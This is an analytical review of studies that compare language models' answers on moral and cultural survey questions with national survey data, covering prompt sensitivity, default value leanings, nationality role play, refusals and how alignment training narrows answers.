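The way software selects a model's words can matter as much as the prompt. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used 143 World Values Survey questions to measure the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The United States and the United Kingdom differed by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and the software drew each word at random according to its probability,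 the model's distance from the United States was 0.022. When the software always took the most probable word, the distance was 0.188. On the same questions, the same model could therefore look close to American opinion or much further from it than Germany is from Iran.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to separate noise from real differences between models. They gave 12 models ten survey questions, including those on homosexuality and abortion, with 30 versions of an instruction to answer as a human being. For each model and question they computed

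noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

where each variation is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations that they could measure. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map of two broad value axes, a distance comparable to that between real countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on the ten-point scale across the wordings, or 0.27 on the scale from -1 to +1. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of them.

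The ratio can overstate fragility because it divides by the variation between models. A fairly steady model can fail on a question simply because all the models agree. Nguyen and Ahmad also didn't name any country, so their results don't show how much a model's estimates for Germany and Malaysia would vary.

### Results that hold up across methods

Unstable answers cast more doubt on low correlations than on high ones. Random errors can hide a model's agreement with a survey, but they are very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.90 over a thousand pairs, and choosing the better of two prompts can't produce one either. The low and negative correlations of older models are therefore weak evidence that those models don't know how countries differ. The best results in *EvalMORAAL* are still good evidence that the models that produced them capture some of these differences.

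One of GPT-3's results also holds up. Naming the country improved the model's match with the Pew survey under both sentence frames and in the multiple-choice format. The result for the World Values Survey is much less secure, because naming the country improved the match slightly with one frame and worsened it greatly with the other.

The finding that models shrink differences between countries is fairly robust, because random errors usually exaggerate those differences. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested on everyday behaviour understated them, whichever prompt they received. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports the same pattern on six cultural dimensions, with the models placing nearly all countries near the middle.

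The variance study's result for small models also holds despite the scaling problem, because the comparison with the variance between issues doesn't depend on the scale. Counting unasked questions as -1.22 would have inflated the survey's average variance, but by less than a tenth if those questions were typical. But shrinkage varies greatly between studies, and Daryani and colleagues found none in at least one recent model.

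Some findings about particular subjects also recur. Eriksson and colleagues' four models largely described the same behaviours well and the same ones badly, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between models. Political violence was the hardest issue in both the earlier correlation study and *EvalMORAAL*, even though the two studies reported very different overall correlations.

Changing a prompt's wording often moves the answer only slightly. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight prompts produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions. But for 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) likewise found that the prompt template mattered less than whether the model was simulating a population with one culture or several.

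The exact correlations and the rankings of models are much less secure. In the earlier correlation study, Llama 3.3 had a correlation of only 0.036 with the World Values Survey, far below the 0.210 of GPT-2 Base, the smallest GPT-2 model. From that study alone, a researcher might have concluded that models had become worse at describing moral opinion over the years.

### How reliable the national averages are

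Even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, they would have to be compared with reliable survey results. Random sampling error in the surveys is a minor problem. If answers within a country have a standard deviation of three points on the ten-point scale, a simple random sample of 1,200 people gives a standard error of about 0.02 on the scale from -1 to +1, which is small even compared with the differences between countries on stealing.

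Differences in how people use the scale are more worrying. As King's College London notes in a report on social attitudes, only the two ends of the World Values Survey's scale had labels, so respondents had to decide for themselves what a 4 or a 7 meant. A reason given in the earlier correlation study for rescaling the averages is that people in some cultures may avoid extreme ratings. But the study used the same formula for every country, which leaves any such difference in place.

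The interviews also took place in different years, from 2017 or 2018 in Nigeria to 2021 in Morocco, so some apparent differences between countries could be due to changes over time.

A national average also hides who holds which opinion. *EvalMORAAL* points to differences between cities and the countryside, between generations, and between minorities and the rest of the population. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses European survey data to separate the influence of country from that of social background. A language model may have learned mainly from a country's online writers or, as Ramezani and Xu suggest, from outsiders who write about it in English. Its estimate could be accurate for one of those groups and still differ from the national average.

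Respondents may also hide their opinions. Libovický notes that in the World Values Survey people give their answers to an interviewer, who records the score. Some people may not want to tell a stranger that they accept homosexuality, especially where it is illegal, or that they see nothing wrong with cheating on taxes. None of the model studies estimates how common this is.

If one person in ten answered 1 when their sincere answer was 6, the national average would fall by 0.11. That would hardly change the overall pattern of differences between countries on homosexuality, but it could change the order of many countries on stealing. A model that had learned people's private opinions from anonymous writing would then look wrong.

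## Whether the model describes a country or answers for itself

Some results conflict because researchers asked the models different questions. A German who knows Malaysia well could report that many Malaysians disapprove of divorce, and still choose 10, the most accepting answer, when asked for a personal opinion. A language model may likewise be able to describe a country's views accurately and still give everyone the same default answer. A study of that default answer can't show how accurately the model can describe the country.

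Researchers have tried four cues. For divorce in Malaysia, they look roughly like this:

| Cue | Example | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | "Can divorce be justified?", in English | The model's default |
| National language | The same question in Malay | Whether the default changes with the language |
| Assigned nationality | "You are a Malaysian national. Can divorce be justified?" | How the model plays a Malaysian |
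| Question about the country | "How do people in Malaysia rate divorce?" | What the model can report about Malaysia |

Only a question about what people in a country think has a factual answer. If the prompt doesn't mention a country, or only changes the language, a model whose answer differs from the Malaysian average hasn't made a mistake about Malaysia. Assigning the model a nationality is an intermediate case, because the task requires information about Malaysians and also requires the model to answer as a typical one.

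### The default when the prompt names no country

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared the default answers of five OpenAI models with survey results from 107 countries and territories. The final version, published in PNAS Nexus in September 2024, covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The study used the ten survey questions behind the map of two broad value axes, including those on homosexuality and abortion. The prompt told the model that it was "an average human being". For all models except GPT-3, the researchers averaged the answers over ten variants of this wording, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen".

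GPT-4o's answers put it 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models' answers leaned towards the tolerance and self-expression end of the map, and away from African and Islamic countries.

Later studies found the same lean in other companies' models. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their 12 models on the map, and all ten, including three Chinese Qwen models, were in the self-expressive half. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models always chose 10, the most accepting answer, on homosexuality, while the mean over the countries in the World Values Survey is about 3.7.

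It is less certain which country the default resembles most. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with six countries on a different set of cultural dimensions. Five of the models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was closest to Australia and very far from Jordan. There is good evidence for a liberal default on sex, abortion and authority, but a model that resembles Americans on one questionnaire may not resemble them on another.

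### Changing the language

Early researchers translated the survey questions because they expected a multilingual model to have learned a people's values along with their language. Arora and colleagues found in 2022 that the models' answers varied between cultures but agreed only weakly with the surveys. Hämmerl and colleagues reported in 2023 that the language of a question affects a model's moral bias, but this effect need not bring the model's answers closer to the opinions of the language's speakers.

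Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) draw this distinction for newer models in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They argue that a model that can communicate in a language doesn't necessarily have an appropriate picture of the culture. Vicario and colleagues collected GPT-4o-mini's answers in the survey languages, and those answers also fit this distinction.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's *LLMs and Cultural Values* compares changing the language of a prompt with asking the model to take a country's perspective. The ten models tested gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Asking for a country's perspective brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than asking for the perspective in English. If the models had stored each country's values mainly with its language,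 doing both should have worked better.

### Assigning a nationality

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as an average person "born in Thailand and living in Thailand", and did the same for every other country. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) replicated the study with five open-weight models, using the shorter "You are a citizen of" followed by the country. The table gives the average distance on the map between a model's answers and each country's survey position.

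| Study | Model | No country | Nationality assigned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% |
| | GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% |
| | GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% |
| Eren and colleagues | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
| | Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
| | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
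| | GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
| | GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |

Naming a nationality in the prompt improved every model's match with the countries on average, though the two oldest models improved least. In Tao and colleagues' study, it brought the models' answers closer to those of 71% to 81% of the countries. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36, which is hard to explain unless the model had learned something about Jordan or its region.

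But the same instruction moved GPT-4o's answers much further from some countries that its default answers already matched. Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Tao and colleagues don't establish why. The model may have answered as a stereotypical Finn. Another possible cause is that the model gave a single answer to each question, while a country's position is an average over many people. If 60% of a country's people trust others, a model answering as a typical citizen has to say either that most people can be trusted or that one needs to be careful, and neither answer matches the average, even if the model could report the 60% figure accurately.

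Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, had a late version of GPT-3 play people of eight nationalities in an interview and used a second model to judge which survey statements the replies supported. The replies differed less between nationalities than the survey answers did. They were also more traditional than the survey answers, especially for Japan and the Czech Republic, whereas default answers lean liberal. The second model may have caused part of this, since it judged a reply that God was "moderately important" to conflict both with the statement that God is very important and with its opposite.

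Wang notes that naming a country can shift a model's answers towards the attitudes that surveys measure there or towards what people say about the country. A model can also apply an answer scale backwards, which would reverse the order of the countries even if its information about them were correct. A poor result from role play is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks information about how countries differ.

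Eren and colleagues' attempt to improve the instruction supports this. They used software to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, choosing versions that reduced the distance on most of the countries and testing the result on the rest. The best method cut Llama 4's distance from 2.01 to 0.82 and improved three of the other models, though Llama 3.3 did best with the simple instruction. Llama 4 may have contained more information about the countries than the simple instruction brought out. But the new prompt could also have corrected a bias that affected all countries alike, for example by making every answer more traditional. Comparing how the model orders the countries under each prompt would separate these explanations.

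### Chinese and American models

If the default came from the country where a model is developed, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and ten from American companies, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. They compared the models' answers to all 19 justifiability items with those of the 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents in the World Values Survey.

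The researchers asked the questions in English or Chinese and told the model that it was a Chinese national, told it that it was an American national, or did not mention nationality. They asked each question 20 times in each of the six conditions and averaged the ratings.

To compare a model with a respondent, they first standardised each one's 19 ratings:

z = (rating − mean of the 19 ratings) / standard deviation of the 19 ratings

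They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists of standardised ratings, *a* and *b*, where Σ means the sum over the 19 issues:

similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

After this standardisation, cosine similarity is the same as a Pearson correlation across the issues. An invented example with three issues shows what it ignores:

| | Stealing | Divorce | Homosexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
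| Respondent A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Respondent B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Respondent A is much more permissive than respondent B, but their similarity is 1 because their ratings rise in the same proportions. The model's similarity to both is 0.69 because it accepts homosexuality more than divorce. The measure therefore tests whether a model and a person accept the same acts more than others, but it can't show whether the model is too strict or too permissive overall.

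All the models that answered every question were closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. With no assigned nationality, their similarity to the Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower on average, even though the researchers compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese and Americans with the answers in English. The gap was about 0.29 for Chinese models and 0.32 for American ones, so the company's country made little difference (the interaction between the respondent's nationality and the model's origin was 0.03).

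The cues also had small effects. Using the respondents' language raised a model's similarity to them by 0.042, and assigning their nationality raised it by 0.038. Switching both cues to Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese respondents and moves it away from Americans, so each effect counts twice in the gap between the two similarities. By a rough calculation, a model would be 0.38 more similar to Americans than to Chinese respondents when answering in English as an American, and still 0.22 more similar to Americans when answering in Chinese as a Chinese national.

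The average Chinese ratings were closer to individual Chinese respondents' ratings than to individual Americans' ratings, so the models could have matched a distinct Chinese pattern. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the gap, that Chinese respondents' answers were harder to predict.

Haslett and colleagues removed one issue at a time to see which contributed most to the gap. It shrank most when they removed homosexuality, parents beating children, casual sex or claiming government benefits without entitlement. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of the other two issues. Removing homosexuality had the largest effect but closed only about a tenth of the gap. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

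The same models also answered a 36-item questionnaire on broader moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, and again all the models' answers were closer to those of Americans. Both the models and the Americans put much more weight on care than Chinese respondents did.

These results are strong evidence that the models share a default that language and role play only partly change. They don't show that the models would describe Chinese opinion inaccurately, because every version of the prompt was a question about the model's own view. The study also covers just two countries, so it doesn't measure how well the models would order 55.

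### Refusals

The main result in Haslett and colleagues' study comes from 15 of the 20 models. Without an assigned nationality, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and DeepSeek-V2 refused to rate some issues, such as abortion, in all 20 runs, so the researchers had to leave them out. With a nationality, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 answered. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 were still left out, as was Yi-34B, which had answered without a nationality. The researchers repeated the analysis of single issues with the remaining 17 models and found the same pattern.

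Nguyen and Ahmad point out that developers train models to be careful with sensitive subjects, which are often the ones that best distinguish countries, so refusals don't remove questions at random. For example, Llama 3.1 refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, refused the question about national pride. The researchers could not place either model on the map.

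A model may decline to answer even when the prompt names a country. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 30 of 1,070 questions about abortion and two of 1,070 about homosexuality. They had to exclude Libya from this model's results and say that the model refused the question about homosexuality in all ten wordings. That can't be right if it refused that question only twice in total.

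Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers less stable. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had declined the survey's question about how important God is. The models' answers to the new wording were less stable than their answers to any other question. When Nguyen and Ahmad restored the original wording, the typical noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

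A study of defaults should therefore report refusals for each issue. If it drops the models or issues with refusals, its results describe only the defaults that models state when they answer.

### Asking what people in the country think

Asking about a country avoids part of this problem because the model doesn't have to endorse the answer. *EvalMORAAL* uses this kind of prompt, as do Daryani and colleagues.

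In the latter study, naming the country reduced the models' distance from the survey by 61% to 71%, compared with 12% to 56% for an assigned nationality in the table above. The models were newer and the map slightly different, so the larger reduction can't be attributed entirely to the question. Wedgwood and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same models both kinds of prompt, and prediction also did better than role play for most of them.

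The default may still slightly affect these estimates. Three of the four models Daryani and colleagues tested placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 units for Claude, 0.09 for GPT-5.5 and 0.12 for Qwen. Gemini did not. These errors are small compared with the distance of about 0.5 to 0.6 when the prompt named no country.

Asking models what people in a country believe is therefore the best test of the view that models have learned how countries differ. If a model does badly under several reasonable wordings, it probably hasn't learned the differences. Bad results when the prompt names no country, or is only translated, don't show whether it has learned them, because those prompts test only how it answers users who ask for its opinion. A model that describes Malaysian views accurately may still give Malaysian users an answer that few Malaysians share.

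### Pictures as a country cue

Some models accept images as well as text, so a user can indicate a country with a picture instead of its name. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) gave six open models pictures of the same person in different national, religious or economic settings. The models listed the moral, ethical and political values they attributed to the person. The researchers sorted these values into broad moral categories and checked whether the models' answers ranked the settings in the same order as people's survey answers did.

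The comparison covers only authority, loyalty and purity, because the World Values Survey and a second moral survey rank countries similarly on these categories. For national settings, the models' average rank correlations ranged from -0.10 to 0.73 with the second survey and from -0.03 to 0.50 with the World Values Survey. Qwen3.6 had the highest correlation with the second survey but reached only 0.18 with the World Values Survey. LLaVA had the highest correlation with the World Values Survey, although at least 98% of the apparent differences between its answers for different settings were ordinary variation between runs. These correlations are too unstable to show that models recognise a country's values from a picture.

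Howard and colleagues then replaced the picture with a sentence naming the setting. Agreement on nationality sometimes improved, so the country's name seems to provide most of the useful information. For religion and economic status, the models depended much more on the image.

A person's appearance could also interfere with the country cue. In American settings, Gemma 3's ordering matched the second survey's in 81% to 94% of comparisons for most groups, but in only 61% when the person looked Middle Eastern, compared with 50% for guessing. These results don't directly test the justifiability items, because the models described one person's values and didn't rate any acts. A newer model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, refused more than 90% of the requests. Howard and colleagues think refusing may be the better response, because even a correct national pattern is a poor basis for judging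 an individual.

### Should the default vary by country?

One argument for varying a model's own answers by country is that a single default can change how people express themselves. Tao and colleagues describe someone who uses an assistant to write emails or social media posts. The text may convey more trust in other people or more support for gender equality than the writer intended, and the writer's coworkers may notice that it doesn't fit local expectations. Over many users and years, these small shifts could change the culture. Haslett and colleagues add that standard training seems to spread the values of a narrow part of humanity, even when a Chinese company does the training under rules that require socialist values.

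The opposing answer is that an assistant shouldn't adopt a moral view because it is common where the user lives. The survey average for wife-beating in Kenya is 3.44 on the ten-point scale, so an assistant that followed national averages would condemn it less firmly when talking to a Kenyan. Eren and colleagues describe research by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models less aligned with WEIRD populations gave more culturally varied answers, but that more of those answers conflicted with human-rights principles.

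Supporters of a varying default can reply that a fixed one isn't neutral either. Haslett and colleagues make this point about harmlessness, a standard aim in training. A model that rates it unjustifiable for parents to beat their children applies a liberal idea of harm that some people reject.

A user's country is a limited guide to the user's opinions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares ten models' answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, using 47 questions from the European Social Survey. The researchers asked the models each question 20 times in English without naming a country, took the most common answer, and scored each person's agreement with it from 0 to 1.

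Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, and their average agreement differed by 0.09. That difference was larger than the one between any two groups defined by education, income, religion or another social characteristic. Giving every country the same social make-up barely changed the differences between countries.

Even so, country alone explained only 7% to 28% of the variation between individuals in how closely they agreed with a model, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much or somewhat less. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%. Agreement with a model is only an indirect measure of people's values, and country would probably explain more in a worldwide sample than in this mostly European one. For most models, country explained much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the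 full set of questions.

If an assistant adjusted its default to the user's country, it would still misjudge many people, including those who disagree with the majority around them. The adjustment might not even be in the right direction, since Wedgwood and colleagues found that mentioning a country often changed the answers considerably, but not always towards those of people there.

Tao and colleagues recommend that users name the cultural perspective they want, which addresses much of the concern about emails and posts. A Jordanian who wants a text to suit local readers can say so, and one who disagrees with most Jordanians doesn't get their view by default. The recommendation doesn't settle what an assistant should say when someone who hasn't mentioned a country asks whether divorce is wrong.

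## Whether alignment training flattens answers on contested issues

Most assistants give liberal answers on sex and abortion by default, and alignment training is an obvious possible cause. It might also explain why some models understate the differences between countries. To test either idea, researchers have to compare a base model with an aligned version of the same model.

Alignment training could flatten answers in two ways. It could narrow the range of answers to one question, so a model that used to rate divorce anywhere from 1 to 10 now nearly always rates it 8. Or it could shrink the differences between countries, such as the gap between the model's ratings for Germany and Malaysia.

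A model can lose the variety of answers within each country without losing the differences between countries, and vice versa. Suppose 70% of people in one country accept an act and 40% do in another. A model that always answers "acceptable" for the first country and "unacceptable" for the second shows no variety within either country, but it exaggerates the 30-point difference between them. If it instead answers "acceptable" 55% of the time for both, its answers still vary but the difference is gone. Only the loss of differences between countries is compression, and nearly all the evidence on alignment training concerns the variety of answers.

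### How a reward can shrink the gap between countries

Alignment training usually consists of instruction tuning on example responses, followed by preference training on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives a simple mathematical description of preference training.

Each possible answer has a reward, a number that developers estimate from the raters' choices. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards. Training then looks for the model that maximises

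average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving them. Rafailov and colleagues note that this penalty helps to keep the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The best possible model under this rule gives each answer the probability

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

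where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any candidate model, the quantity to maximise equals β log Z minus β times the candidate's divergence from the model in the formula. Z is the same for every candidate, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the candidate and the formula agree exactly.

With only two possible answers, Z cancels out:

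odds after = odds before × exp((reward for "acceptable" − reward for "unacceptable") / β)

Preference training therefore adds a bonus to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer the approving answer to the same degree whichever country the question names, the bonus is the same for every country. The following numbers are an illustration, with a bonus of 2:

| | Country A | Country B | Gap |
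|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "acceptable" before | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability of "acceptable" after | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Log-odds before | 1.386 | -0.847 | 2.23 |
| Log-odds after | 3.386 | 1.153 | 2.23 |
| Most probable answer before | acceptable | unacceptable | different |
| Most probable answer after | acceptable | acceptable | none |

Training would appear to have removed more than half of the difference between the countries if a researcher compared the probabilities, and all of it if they recorded only the most probable answer. A log-probability score, which is a difference of logarithms, would show no flattening. The model still distinguishes the two countries as sharply as before, but its replies show the difference less.

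A slight preference among raters can produce such a bonus. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 2 needs a reward difference of only 0.2, and under the assumption above, raters would then prefer the approving answer just 55% of the time. The trained model can therefore become nearly certain to give an answer that only a narrow majority of raters preferred.

The same bonus can also widen a gap. If the model starts at 0.30 for one country and 0.05 for another, a bonus of 2 moves them to 0.76 and 0.28, and the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.48. Gaps shrink when training pushes the answers for both countries towards the same end of the scale, and they grow when it moves those answers from one end towards the middle. People in most countries lean towards rejecting homosexuality, so a push towards approval could at first widen the gaps between countries on that issue.

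Rescaling the log-probability scores to the interval from -1 to +1 can also shrink the gaps between countries, even when the raw gaps are intact. If every issue gets the same bonus, the rescaled scores don't change. But if raters reward approval of divorce and condemnation of stealing, the raw scores for those issues move apart. If that widens the full range of scores, rescaling shrinks every gap between countries.

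All of this assumes that the reward for an answer does not depend on the country. That is plausible when the model answers in its own voice, or when raters dislike any reply that condemns homosexuality. But when the question is what Malaysians think about divorce, a rater may reward an accurate reply. The reward would then depend on the country, and training could make the model's estimates differ more between countries.

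### Which stage changes a model's stance

The formula's starting model has already been through instruction tuning, so the formula covers only the preference stage. Instruction tuning may matter more. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through both stages. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to rate how supportive, opposed or neutral each reply was towards the topic.

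Instruction tuning changed the models' stances early, and the direction depended on the training examples. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. When the researchers trained the smallest Llama model on WildChat, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

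Preference training on a popular public dataset had smaller effects. On abortion, none of the three methods tested changed the probability of any stance by more than 0.13. But one method raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27, so the researchers' description of the changes as minimal doesn't fit every topic.

Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is consistent with the formula. In standard preference data, the preferred and rejected responses usually take nearly the same stance, so raters choose on other grounds and the reward difference between approving and disapproving answers is close to zero. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two responses took different stances, preference training could change the model's stance.

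The worked example therefore describes what preference training can do. Preference training probably wasn't the main cause of these open models' stances. Companies rarely publish their preference data, so a commercial assistant could have received a much larger bonus on moral questions. None of the experiments compared countries.

### The range of answers within a country

Ziaei's comparison is the most relevant recent one for survey research because it follows one model, Tulu 3, through alignment training and uses World Values Survey questions. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 3 by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters, and released a version after each stage. The last stage used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

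Each version received about 60 words describing a real respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general values, then predicted that person's answer. The test covered six questions, including those on homosexuality and wife-beating, and respondents from 12 countries. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predicted answers by that of the real ones.

| Version | Spread within WEIRD countries, as a share of the survey's | Spread within other countries | Correct predictions | Distance from the real distribution of answers |
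|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
| After the final stage | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% | 0.69 |

The base model's predictions varied more than people's answers did. Instruction tuning cut the overall ratio of model variation to human variation from 1.22 to 0.59, and the later training stages changed it little. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that most of the change happens in the first stage.

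Some of the lost variety was probably noise. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of the four versions. Ziaei calculated that the best possible single guess from such a description would show only about 31% of the real spread. By that standard, even the instruction-tuned model varied its answers more than the description justified.

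Noise doesn't easily explain why the loss was so uneven. The base model had the same ratio in WEIRD countries as elsewhere, but after instruction tuning the ratio was almost twice as high in WEIRD countries. The descriptions were only slightly less informative about people in the other countries, which can't explain so large a gap.

Part of the drop could come from the prompt, because the base model received plain text to complete while the later versions received a chat prompt. This difference is hard to avoid. Ziaei sometimes calls Qwen 3.5 "unaligned", but it had been instruction-tuned, so the Llama model is the only true base model in the study. The published results for single questions omit the Llama model, so they don't show how alignment training affected its answers on homosexuality.

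Nor do the ratios, which describe the spread within countries, show whether the averages of different countries moved closer together.

### Base and aligned models on global opinion questions

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) makes an earlier and broader comparison. It uses GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 survey questions that the researchers compiled at Anthropic, 2,203 from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey. Most concern subjects such as politics, technology, religion and ethnicity, so a result for the whole set may not hold for divorce or euthanasia.

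Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, asked base models and their aligned counterparts 741 of these questions without naming a country. To get base models to choose an option, they placed three answered questions before each test question. They did this five times, choosing the example answers at random, and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option.

They then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of people choosing each option, where 0 means identical. They also computed the entropy of each set of probabilities, which is zero if one option gets everything and 1.39 for an even split over four options. Entropy averaged 0.99 for American respondents.

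| Base model and aligned version | Distance from US answers, base | Distance from US answers, aligned | Entropy, base | Entropy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
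| GPT-3 family | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

Every aligned model was further from American opinion than its base model, and the results for Japan and Germany were similar. The GPT-3 row is the least reliable because Sorensen and colleagues couldn't confirm that one of the two OpenAI models is the aligned version of the other.

The base models may score well partly because they spread their probabilities widely. All of them had higher entropy than people's answers, and LLaMA came close to an even split over four options. Under this measure, an even split can be close to people's answers even if the model hasn't learned which option is more popular. If 60% of people choose one option and 40% the other, a model that gives each option 50% is at a distance of about 0.07, while a model that has learned which option is more popular, and always chooses it, is at about 0.40. Dominguez-Olmedo and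 colleagues found a similar effect with the American Community Survey.

Sorensen and colleagues checked for this by randomly shuffling each model's probabilities among the answer options. This leaves the entropy unchanged but removes any match between the options the model prefers and the ones people prefer.

| Base model and aligned version | Distance from US answers after shuffling, base | Distance after shuffling, aligned | Extra distance of the aligned model, shuffled | Extra distance of the aligned model, unshuffled |
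|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA and Alpaca | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA and Tulu | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma (7 billion) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3 family | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

All the distances grew, so the models' original choices contained some information about people's opinions. But the aligned models were still further from the survey than the base models, by at least as much as before. The concentration of probability is therefore enough to explain the whole difference between base and aligned models. For the American answers, having the right labels reduced the distance at least as much in the aligned models as in the base models. This is some evidence that alignment training had not made the models worse at picking the options people favour,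 though such reductions are hard to compare between models with very different entropies.

Sorensen and colleagues thus have good evidence for a narrower range of answers. They couldn't test for compression, because they compared the same set of model probabilities with each country.

### Narrow answers and exaggerated differences

Durmus and colleagues did name countries in some prompts, but they tested only an aligned model. One of their examples shows one kind of flattening without the other. In the survey, about 31% of both Americans and Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. With no country named, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model raised the probability to 73.9%. It gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose that answer.

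The model's answer about Russia was too narrow, since it left out a large group of Russians. But naming the country shifted the model's answer by 73 percentage points on a question where Russians and Americans objected equally often. If the model had compressed differences between countries, its answer should have shifted too little. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned superficial associations, and its written explanation appealed to Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values.

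In this example's default answer, the model put 67.3% on "depends on the situation", which was listed as an ordinary option. The dataset marks that option as volunteered, meaning interviewers didn't offer it and recorded it only if a respondent brought it up. People might have chosen it more often had they seen the same list as the model.

Because the study had no base model for comparison, it can't show what alignment training contributed. Durmus and colleagues did vary the amount of training with human feedback, and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The raters were mainly North American, so if training on their preferences steadily pulled the model towards American opinion, more of it should have made the model's answers more American.

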